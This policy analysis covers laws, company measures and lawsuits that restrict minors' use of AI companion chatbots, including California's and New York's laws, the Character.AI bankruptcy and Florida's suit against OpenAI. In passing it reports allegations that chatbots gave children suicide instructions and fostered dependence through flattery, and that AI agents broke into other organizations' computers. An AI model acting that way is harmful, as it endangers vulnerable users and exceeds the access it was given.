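| SB 243, California | Companion chatbots | All ages; extra duties for known minors | Suicide protocol; break reminders for minors every three hours | Customer service, some game characters and voice assistants | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | In force since January 2026; Adam's Law removes the extra duties for minors |
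| Adam's Law (SB 1119), California | Companion chatbots | Under 18, with some rules changing at 16 | Limit features; assess risks; offer parental controls | As SB 243, plus university and workplace use | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | Signed; most duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| S9051, New York | Most generative AI chatbots | Under 18 | Remove 12 features | Customer service and research tools confined to their purpose; internal business use | $25,000 per violation, plus other remedies | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

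The penalties are hard to compare because the laws count violations differently. California's penalty for negligence is up to $5,000 for each child affected, much less than the GUARD Act's $250,000, but a failure that affected 100,000 children in the state could cost up to $500 million.

California's laws also appear to leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and the deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacement duties begin six months later. During those six months, companies would still need a suicide protocol, but state law would no longer require them to remind children to take breaks or to keep sexually explicit images from children. The legislature could close the gap with a short amendment.

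Adam's Law had wide support. The state Senate passed an earlier version 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), and Lecher reports that OpenAI backed the law because it kept useful tools available to young people. A company benefits from a rule that lets it keep its teenage users, but supporting the rule also makes it harder for the company to claim later that the duties are impossible to meet.

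Congress has moved more slowly. The House of Representatives approved a child-safety package on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, some concerning chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

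ITIF, a think tank, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in the states. It fears a patchwork of rules and criticizes the GUARD Act for not overriding state laws. However, the bill protects only state laws that are at least as strict as its own rules, so it might override weaker ones.

Governments elsewhere have adopted or proposed some of the same options. Since March 2026, Australia's online safety codes have required companies to keep minors from sexual and self-harm material on AI companion chatbots, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a first draft of rules on human-like AI that would require a guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companionship services. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would bring all AI chatbots under the illegal-content duties in its Online Safety Act. In November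 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with a parent's consent. The EU Kids Act, proposed in September 2026, is not yet law.

### Rules that depend on a company's conduct

Most of these rules apply regardless of a company's safety record. The GUARD Act would require a companion service to exclude minors even if its record were spotless. In New York, a company that had broken its safety commitments could keep its young users by removing the 12 features.

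AB 1064, a 2025 California bill, would have come closer to a conditional restriction by barring children from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Child advocates thought it would protect children better than SB 243, according to CalMatters (2025). Newsom vetoed it, warning that it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because the bill, like Virginia's HB 635, set a condition that probably no language model could meet.

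California's SB 243 prohibits a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child, unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and publishes the details. But the law sets no minimum success rate, so a company could meet this condition with a protocol that often fails.

Adam's Law sets a more demanding condition for memory, which companies can turn on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only if they have effective controls to stop it from weakening their safety measures. This is a promising model for other features because the condition addresses a particular danger and companies can meet it without losing all their young users. But outside checks will come late, since existing services have until January 2029 to complete their first independent audit, and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

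None of the American laws and bills in the table makes access depend on whether a company kept its earlier promises. An attorney general who wants that kind of restriction would have to seek it in a case against that company.

### What counts as a companion

A restriction on companion chatbots covers only products that meet its definition. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. New York's older companion law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". To be covered, a system must do this in all three of these ways: remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

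California's definition of a companion chatbot would probably cover a homework assistant that remembers which topics a pupil finds difficult if it will also chat about a quarrel with her best friend, because it could then meet a social need. The state exempts bots used only for "productivity and analysis related to source information", which might include a tutor that discusses only the textbook. In New York, the assistant is probably not a companion, because remembering that she struggles with fractions is not enough. It could become one if its designers made it ask how she was feeling and then discuss her family, unless the company showed that it had primarily designed and marketed the product for research or technical help.

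A fantasy game might include an innkeeper that runs on a language model and remembers the player's exploits. California exempts a game character only if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. An innkeeper that responds sympathetically when a player writes about wanting to die would lose the exemption. The developer therefore has a reason to block the subject, and should show a crisis line outside the character's dialogue so that the player still gets help. New York has no exemption for games, but its definition usually wouldn't cover the innkeeper, because the innkeeper talks about an imaginary knight's affairs rather than the player's personal ones.

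The definitions differ most over a general-purpose chatbot that a lonely teenager treats as a friend. California's probably covers it, since the chatbot can meet a social need whatever its maker intended. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that purpose does not determine whether the law covers a bot outside the exemptions, and expects more chatbots to meet the definition as AI improves. In New York, OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for work and study, and that a teenager's friendship with it doesn't change the design. This argument would be weaker if ChatGPT regularly asked about the teenager's mood unprompted.

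The amended GUARD Act takes a third approach, based on behaviour. A chatbot can count as a companion if it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user" in a way that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. ChatGPT could then be a companion when a teenager tells it about a breakup, but not when she asks it about algebra. To keep her as a user, OpenAI might train ChatGPT to deflect talk about the breakup, which could leave her with less support. EFF worries that the definition might even cover a customer-service bot that sympathises with a frustrated customer.

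New York's new law largely avoids the argument by covering any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. That includes the homework assistant, the innkeeper and ChatGPT. This breadth is tolerable in a law that removes features, although a tutor that remembers a pupil's dyslexia from last week might break the memory rule. It would do far more harm in a ban, where a mistake deprives minors of a whole product. The California Broadband & Video Association, an industry group, has argued for replacing California's definition with New York's older, narrower one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of another chatbot bill.

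### Drawing the line at 13, 15, 16 or 18

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, asked parents and child psychology experts what they would allow. The researchers chose eight excerpts from 253 conversations donated by eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts each read up to four excerpts and explained what worried them. The sample was small and came from an online recruitment service, and the study collected opinions about risk but did not measure harm. However, the participants judged real conversations, which most people who debate age limits have never seen.

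They largely agreed that sexually explicit conversations were wrong for anyone under 18. On milder romance, 12 participants were willing to accept it under some conditions, while six rejected it for all minors. The experts were more tolerant, with seven accepting it and two rejecting it, compared with five and four among the parents. (Those figures add up to nine parents, one more than the study interviewed, so there is a small error somewhere.)

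Most large services admit users at 13. Participants who accepted some romance thought that crushes and flirting could be useful practice even at 12 or 13, but Adam's Law treats simulated romantic interest as unsuitable until 18. None of the donated conversations came from a child under 13, so the interviews offer little support for 13 as a minimum age.

Denmark and France have favoured 15 as an age limit for social media. For chatbots, some of Yu and colleagues' participants would allow kissing or suggestive themes between 14 and 17, while others would wait until 18. Nobody identified 15 as the age at which the risk changes.

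California treats memory differently from age 16, and it also requires companies to let parents switch off access for children under 16, but not for older ones. The interviews don't show that 16 is safer than 15 for this rule either. The better argument for the cutoff is that older teenagers have a stronger claim to make their own decisions and keep some things from their parents.

The GUARD Act and New York's law use 18 as the age threshold throughout. The interviews support that age for explicit sexual content but not for everything else the two measures cover. Participants were cautiously positive about emotional support, for instance, as long as the chatbot acted as an outlet or a step towards human help and did not encourage attachment. A law that followed their views would set different ages for different features, perhaps 18 for sexual content and 14 for a fictional first kiss. Companies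 would have to tell younger teenagers from older ones, as well as teenagers from adults.

Participants also considered factors other than age. They objected to adult characters courting teenagers and to chatbots that introduced romance when the user had not. Legislators could ban both for all minors without deciding at what age romantic stories become appropriate. Experts paid particular attention to patterns such as several hours of use a day or repeated references to self-harm, while parents tended to react to a single alarming line.

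Several participants thought maturity mattered more than age, but a statute can't measure maturity. A troubled 17-year-old may be in more danger than a contented 13-year-old, and some adults are in danger too. California's suicide protocol applies to users of any age.

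## Restrictions that companies impose themselves

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, although no American law required it to. Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers a few months later. OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and gave their parents new controls. A company can act faster than a legislature and knows its own product better, but it can also lift a restriction later or sell the product to an owner who lifts it.

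### How Character.AI closed its chats

After Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, the company made a first round of promises. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* lists them as parental controls, stronger filters, notices about time spent and, eventually, a separate model for minors' accounts. Character.AI did not promise to verify users' ages.

The ParentsTogether audit showed in 2025 that these promises did not fix the product. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General sued Character.AI, alleging that it lacked parental controls and adequate content filtering. The company had by then begun emailing parents a weekly summary of their child's activity, so the disagreement may be partly about whether a summary counts as a parental control.

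On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first and lower the limit over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Minors kept their accounts and could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, so this was a feature restriction, though it removed the main thing people used the service for.

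Character.AI's explanation makes it hard to see what would end the restriction. K-12 Dive quotes the company as saying that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Better controls can't remove that concern. The company was in effect accepting the clinicians' argument about the product itself, and it named no conditions for reopening the chats. The newsletter article *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users* nevertheless describes minors as "temporarily barred" from parts of the service, and a teenager reading the news that week could easily have expected to return.

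### Minors who still got through

The restriction only works on users whom Character.AI recognizes as minors. Before it took effect, a child could enter a false birth date, as the Welsh government's education site Hwb warned. The company said it would combine its own age model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but the next morning Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks.

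A year later, 40 attorneys general criticized the restriction in a notice to the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they objected that it misses minors whom the company takes for adults, that minors can get around it, and that it doesn't cover Stories, a guided format in which users pick characters and steer a plot. Kentucky had already complained about Stories in January.

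The objection about Stories is weaker, because a guided plot gives a child less room to confide in a character than an open chat does. Still, Stories can't be assumed safe, since the ParentsTogether audit tested only chats. The objection about age is more serious, but its scale is harder to measure. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't estimate how many minors got through the new checks, and there seems to be no independent audit of them. An audit would be fairly simple to run. Testers could register 100 accounts as adults, write on them as 14-year-olds would, and count how many still had open-ended chat after two weeks.

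### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential litigation liabilities. The attorneys general filed their notice two days later. They worried that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes as "not compulsory". They wanted any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to check ages with something better than a self-declared birth date. According to Bot Mutiny, the states had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy. There was therefore no settlement in place when the company went up for sale.

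The states had good reason to worry about the sale documents. Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that a draft contract in early November left out all nine of their conditions. The signed version of 16 November contained statements by Character.AI about age assurance and minors, but these lapsed on the day the sale closed. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) adds that the buyer did not commit to any safety rules after that date. The contract also required a court order that imposed no duties on the buyer without the buyer's agreement.

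That buyer was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Character.AI wanted to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge insisted on a name. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, arguing that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). They also asked the court to keep children's chats out of any sale (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026).

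They seem to have won part of this. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from $10 million, and that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court hearing is on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects the sale to close around the end of the month.

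The exclusion probably covers fewer children than it appears to. By March 2025 people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The attorneys general think the company recorded many other minors as adults between 2022 and 2025, when it had no adequate age verification. If minors opened just 5% of the remaining 19.5 million accounts, nearly a million minors' accounts would transfer with the platform. If someone joined at 15 and has since turned 18, the buyer may also receive everything they wrote as a child, because the announcement excludes the accounts of "under-18 users" and does not mention chats that adults wrote as minors.

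The announcement also does not mention the restriction on minors' chats. Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI, but a new owner could sincerely believe it was meeting those standards while reopening chat to 16-year-olds with a better filter. New York's and California's new laws would not prevent this, because they let minors keep chatting and so require less than Character.AI has been doing voluntarily.

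The court could close this gap by writing the restriction into the order that approves the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court has already ordered an independent ombudsman to review the sale. However, the ombudsman's subject is privacy, and a buyer could protect old chats while inviting minors to start new ones. A judge also has to consider that attaching conditions to the platform might reduce what creditors receive or lead the buyer to withdraw. These concerns make it harder to negotiate child safety for the first time during a sale. If the states had obtained a court-approved settlement in 2025, bidders would have known about the restriction from the start and could have adjusted their bids, though the states would still have had to make sure that it bound the new owner.

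### Meta's AI characters

In August 2025, Reuters exposed Meta's internal policy on romantic chats with children. The company then said it would train its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers. That October it promised controls that would let parents switch off a teenager's private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics came up.

In January 2026, before it had introduced those controls, Meta announced that it would stop letting teenagers worldwide use its AI characters until a new version was ready. This covered accounts with a teenager's birth date and accounts that Meta's software flagged as probably belonging to teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant, for example to get help with an essay or talk about a bad day.

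Meta's measure is the closest of the three companies' to a pause, because Meta called it temporary and tied its end to a product launch. But Meta would schedule that launch itself, and it set no failure rate or outside test that the new characters would have to pass. The parental approval that ITIF points to doesn't make up for this, because parents can't know whether the new characters behave better than the ones Meta withdrew.

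### OpenAI's parental controls

OpenAI introduced its parental controls on 29 September 2025, meeting its own one-month deadline. A parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours and switch off memory, voice and image generation, and the teenager's account gets stricter content rules. Parents can't read the conversations. A teenager can end the link, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

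OpenAI delivered the promised controls on time, but some have worked better than others. Quiet hours are a simple setting, and any family can check in one evening whether ChatGPT stops responding at the set time. The safety alerts depend on software recognizing a crisis from a teenager's own words, and in the 2026 audits most of them failed to arrive. A company can therefore truthfully say that it introduced the controls it promised, even if the one parents would care about most doesn't work.

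The controls also don't protect a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's. OpenAI has partly fixed this with age prediction and with ChatGPT for Teens, whose protections don't depend on a linked parent.

### How to withdraw a chatbot that some teenagers depend on

Most teenagers who lose access to a chatbot will be annoyed for a few days, but a few will lose something they rely on. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied what teenagers write about companion chatbots on Reddit. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 communities down to 3,930, then extracted 17,053 quotations and grouped them by topic. Users described comfort and practice for real relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. They felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the companion even though they knew it was artificial. Some users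 supported protecting minors but described losing all access at once as harmful.

The study can't show how common such reactions are. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress or overuse, so contented and indifferent users had little chance of appearing. A language model judged from the text whether the writer was likely to be 13 to 17. When the team checked 1,000 posts, about 95% of those labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but the model had missed roughly a quarter of the teenage posts. No one verified the writers' ages. The quotations are good evidence that sudden loss distresses some young users, which is enough to justify planning for it.

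Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier work on ending relationships with chatbots, which recommends notice, support during the transition, histories that users can take with them, and real user control. Character.AI gave 27 days' notice in 2025 and reduced chat time in steps. Its first limit, two hours a day, was well above the average user's time on the service, so only heavy users would have noticed it at first. This was a sensible way to begin because heavy users have the most to adjust to.

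The company, rather than the chatbot character, should announce the restriction in plain words, giving the date, the reason and any conditions for return. A child who already feels responsible for a companion's feelings could take a farewell from the character very badly, and it would be worse if the character pleaded for one last conversation.

Tapering leaves children exposed to the fault for several more weeks. The company can reduce this exposure by removing the dangerous part immediately. Character.AI, for example, could have ended all romantic and sexual role-play for minors on the first day and phased out the fantasy adventures over a month. A taper also gives a determined child time to open a second account as an adult, though it gives parents time to find out what their child has been using. Nobody appears to have compared gradual withdrawal with sudden withdrawal, so the case for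 tapering rests on users' accounts and common sense. If the chatbot is giving children instructions for suicide, the company should shut it down that day and focus on the other steps.

Exporting chat history matters more than adults might realize. A teenager may have written half a novel with a character, or may want to keep a conversation that helped. The same history may also contain things the teenager never wants anyone to see. The company should offer both a download and permanent deletion, and send the download to the teenager's own account rather than a shared family inbox.

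Referral to human help is the step that companies are most likely to reduce to a link, and the Raine case suggests that a link may achieve little. A better plan would start with the users most at risk. Character.AI assigned internal risk scores to users it had flagged, so it had at least a rough list of whom to contact first. It could have offered those minors a conversation with a trained counsellor before their access ended, and arranged extra capacity with crisis lines for the final week. Using the scores this way would have been intrusive, but less so than transferring them to a buyer, which the November sale terms allowed.

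Minors on Character.AI may now lose access again. If their accounts do not transfer, they will presumably lose their stories and characters when the sale closes, less than a month after the announcement. The company promised adult users uninterrupted access to their characters and chat histories, but it did not describe a download option, a gradual phase-out or support for minors.

### Why companies act or hold back

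The companies were all facing legal pressure when they took these measures. Character.AI announced its restriction the day after two senators introduced the GUARD Act, with several families' lawsuits pending. Meta withdrew its characters days before a trial in New Mexico over child safety, and OpenAI promised parental controls within a week of the Raines' lawsuit. The companies may already have been working on some of these changes, so the dates don't prove that the lawsuits caused them, but the lawsuits very likely contributed.

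Josh Golin of Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, called Character.AI's decision promising but said that technology companies had usually failed to keep promises made under government pressure. Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI's Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025) calls for laws that would make the restriction standard for every AI company. Golin was right that something firmer than voluntary promises is needed, although Character.AI did remove the chats when it said it would.

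Some companies lose far more than others by excluding minors. Only about a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts had a declared age under 18, and AI characters were a small part of Meta's business. OpenAI has much more to lose, because most American teenagers use ChatGPT and many of them will be paying customers in a few years. That probably explains OpenAI's preference for controls better than any difference in concern for children.

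The prospect of losing users also discourages companies from checking ages carefully. A company that removes only the minors who admit their age loses few users and can still announce a ban. Stricter checks may show that far more of its users are children. Character.AI had some reason to suspect this, since most users who gave an age in its official Discord community were minors.

Companies that restrict minors' use also risk losing users to rivals. Character.AI called its own steps "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Campaigners asked OpenAI, xAI and Meta to follow Character.AI, and only Meta did anything comparable. That risk supports Bernstein's case for a common standard, though companies can also use it as an excuse to wait for one.

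The bankruptcy is poor evidence that restricting minors ruins a company. The company blamed its costs and potential liabilities, and lawsuits over past harm would have continued whatever it did in 2025. The attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026 and the company reported 12 million current users, but these figures may come from different dates and count different things. The remaining users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the service, according to Bot Mutiny. The business also seems to have kept some value without its declared minors, since the winning bidder at the auction agreed to pay more than three times its first offer for the platform without their accounts.

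## Restrictions ordered by regulators and courts

Character.AI was free to lift its limits on minors, so the attorneys general in its bankruptcy worried that the next owner might lift them. A regulator or court can make such limits binding, even where there is no law about chatbots. Florida's attorney general, for example, wants a judge to bar every minor in the state from using ChatGPT, relying mostly on older laws against misleading customers and endangering the public.

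### How a false safety claim breaks the law

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices in the United States, and every state has a similar law. A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. The government doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The commission also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a company that advertises an untested safeguard may break the law even if the safeguard later turns out to work.

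In such a case over OpenAI's parental alerts, for example, a state might use test accounts or OpenAI's own records to show that alerts rarely arrive when a child writes explicitly about suicide. It would also have to show that the promise mattered, perhaps because parents relied on it when they let their children use ChatGPT. The promise's vague wording might protect OpenAI, but not if it gave parents a false overall impression.

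Vague praise is harder to challenge than a specific safety claim because courts usually treat a boast such as "the best chatbot for families" as opinion. A statement that a filter blocks sexual role-play on teenagers' accounts can be proved false. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer for children.

The law against unfair practices partly closes this gap, because it applies even to a company that promised nothing. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A 13-year-old can hardly avoid a danger she doesn't recognize. But the state also has to weigh the benefits, so evidence on whether chatbots help minors with homework or give them emotional support is relevant.

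Even clear deception doesn't automatically justify excluding minors. The most direct remedy is an order to stop making the false claim, and OpenAI could comply by rewriting a web page. An official who wants minors off the service has to show that the product itself endangers them, or that the company can't be trusted to fix it while minors keep using it.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Highlands County circuit court on 1 June 2026. The lawsuit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants damages, repayment of profits and up to $10,000 per violation. Uthmeier spoke of "potentially up to billions of dollars" in penalties,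 according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens with material from OpenAI's web page on parental controls and rejects it as untrue. It also cites a LinkedIn post about ChatGPT keeping teenagers safe by default. The office alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida are under 13, the service's minimum age. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in June the office asked for an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from these children without a parent's consent.

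Much of Florida's complaint against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT's general reliability. The state objects to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. These points reveal little about whether ChatGPT is safe for minors. The more relevant allegations concern suicide and violence. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarizes the state's claim that ChatGPT gave instructions to children who were considering suicide. *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026) reports that the 83-page complaint presents OpenAI's product decisions alongside such incidents. The attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the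 company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If documents confirm this, they would help the state's case more than the advertisements would.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court. By mid-July, Florida wanted it sent back to state court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and said they were an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). Florida had prepared for this dispute by stating in its complaint that it made no federal claims and cited federal statutes only as a guide to public policy.

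The federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, after the federal proceedings had taken up most of the summer. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on the violation of a federal law. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that federal children's privacy law overrides part of Florida's case.

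On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that restrains a party until the court decides the case. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the two main requests are to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party. Stan also lists requests that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards. The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations.

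Of these requests, only the one to bar minors would take away the help they get with schoolwork. An order against false claims would leave teenagers' access unchanged, and an order against first-person language would change how ChatGPT talks. Kim and colleagues' experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds gives some reason to think that this change in language would reduce emotional closeness.

### The test for a temporary injunction

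Florida courts ordinarily grant a temporary injunction only if the applicant shows that it is substantially likely to win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. Federal courts use a similar test. A court document in an unrelated federal case (Docket Alarm, 2025) calls a temporary restraining order an "extraordinary" remedy that requires the applicant to make "a clear showing" on every factor.

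Florida probably has its best chance of winning on the safety claims made to parents, because it can compare particular statements with what the product does. The allegation about children's data is less certain to succeed. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires parental consent before a company collects personal information from children under 13, but a service aimed at a general audience has this duty only if the company actually knows a user is that young. Showing that many children use ChatGPT doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI knew which accounts were theirs.

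The product-liability claims depend partly on whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one in three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida had already let Megan Garcia pursue product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's app. That decision came before any trial and doesn't bind the Highlands County court, though the judge there might find it persuasive.

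A public nuisance is a condition that endangers the health or safety of a community. Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The nuisance theory would apply to the product itself, whatever OpenAI had said about it, but it is the riskier theory because some courts refuse to apply nuisance law to products sold lawfully. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021, when it threw out the state's opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

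**Irreparable harm.** No payment can undo a child's death, and audits found that ChatGPT still missed some clear signs of a crisis. Florida's appeals courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a public agency enforces a law that provides for injunctions, so the state may not need to show that any particular child will be hurt before trial.

The evidence in the motion fits the request less well. Much of it concerns AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers, including those of the company Hugging Face and an Australian health department site. These incidents are serious, but keeping teenagers off ChatGPT wouldn't have prevented them. On minors, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes the motion's line about researchers whose first reaction was "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails". Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering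 Digital Hate, said this about the tests behind *Fake Friend* in 2025. OpenAI had changed its models by the time Florida filed its motion, and had launched ChatGPT for Teens six weeks earlier.

Common Sense Media's October audit would be much better evidence, since it tested the teen version on teenagers' accounts. The audit came out after the motion, but Florida could ask the court to consider it. The state will also have to explain why it waited almost four months after suing to ask for urgent protection. The dispute in federal court explains much of that delay, but not the part in June.

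The requirement that money be an inadequate remedy should be the easiest for Florida to meet. Penalties would come after a trial and go to the state, so they would do little for a teenager who is in danger now. The court may also presume that money is inadequate.

In assessing the public interest, a judge has to weigh the harm that the order might prevent against the loss of help with schoolwork and the risk that teenagers move to less safe chatbots. Florida can argue that a few months without a chatbot is a small loss compared with a suicide, but that is persuasive only if excluding minors would prevent suicides that a narrower order would not.

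That comparison seems to be the weakest part of the motion. The court could instead bar OpenAI from making the disputed claims and order it to fix the alerts, without taking ChatGPT away from students. Even a judge who believed most of Florida's evidence could reasonably prefer that remedy.

An injunction must also state clearly what the defendant may not do, because violating it can be punished as contempt of court. A ban on serving minors is clear in principle, although OpenAI would have to work out which users are under 18 and in Florida. A ban on prolonging conversations is much vaguer. It isn't clear whether a chatbot would violate it by asking a student if she wants another practice question.

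### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's public reply to the motion doesn't discuss the four requirements. Walker and Lotz quote spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying the company wants to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". In June, another spokesperson told NPR that minors need significant protection and that OpenAI had built it into its products.

Pusateri's point is fair when addressed to legislators, because teenagers who leave ChatGPT can open an account elsewhere, but it is a weak defence in court. A judge can restrain only the parties to the case, and competitors' similar conduct doesn't excuse a company that misled parents. The June statement is more relevant, but it depends on whether the protections work, which is the question in dispute.

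Florida's motion against OpenAI makes what it calls "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". It cites company statements in favour of slowing AI development, and OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The statements support Florida's request about new models but not its request about minors, because a company can want outside limits on frontier research without agreeing that a 16-year-old shouldn't use ChatGPT.

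OpenAI could also point to the parental controls it has introduced, or argue that people rather than chatbots cause the injuries. It is also likely to raise a free-speech defence, since the parties in one of the Florida State University suits are already disputing one (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The Highlands County court does not appear to have ruled on Florida's motion by early December 2026, more than nine weeks after the state filed it. Minors in Florida can still use ChatGPT. The losing side can appeal without waiting for the trial, so even a ruling this winter may not settle whether minors keep that access.

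### The suits by nine other states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. The states have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. Together with Florida's case, judges in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel, and they could rule differently on nearly the same evidence.

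Besides challenging the age ratings, the eight states say that OpenAI falsely described ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", used its non-profit status to appear safer than it was, and did not fulfill a pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power. The pledge is fairly easy to check, because OpenAI's accounts should show how much computing power the safety teams received. It's less clear that many parents knew about the pledge, which matters if the states have to show that it could affect a parent's decision.

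Some allegations concern the product more than the marketing. The states argue that the product's flattery and imitation of human emotion manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without getting proper consent or doing enough to find out which users are children. Montana adds claims under its privacy law, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

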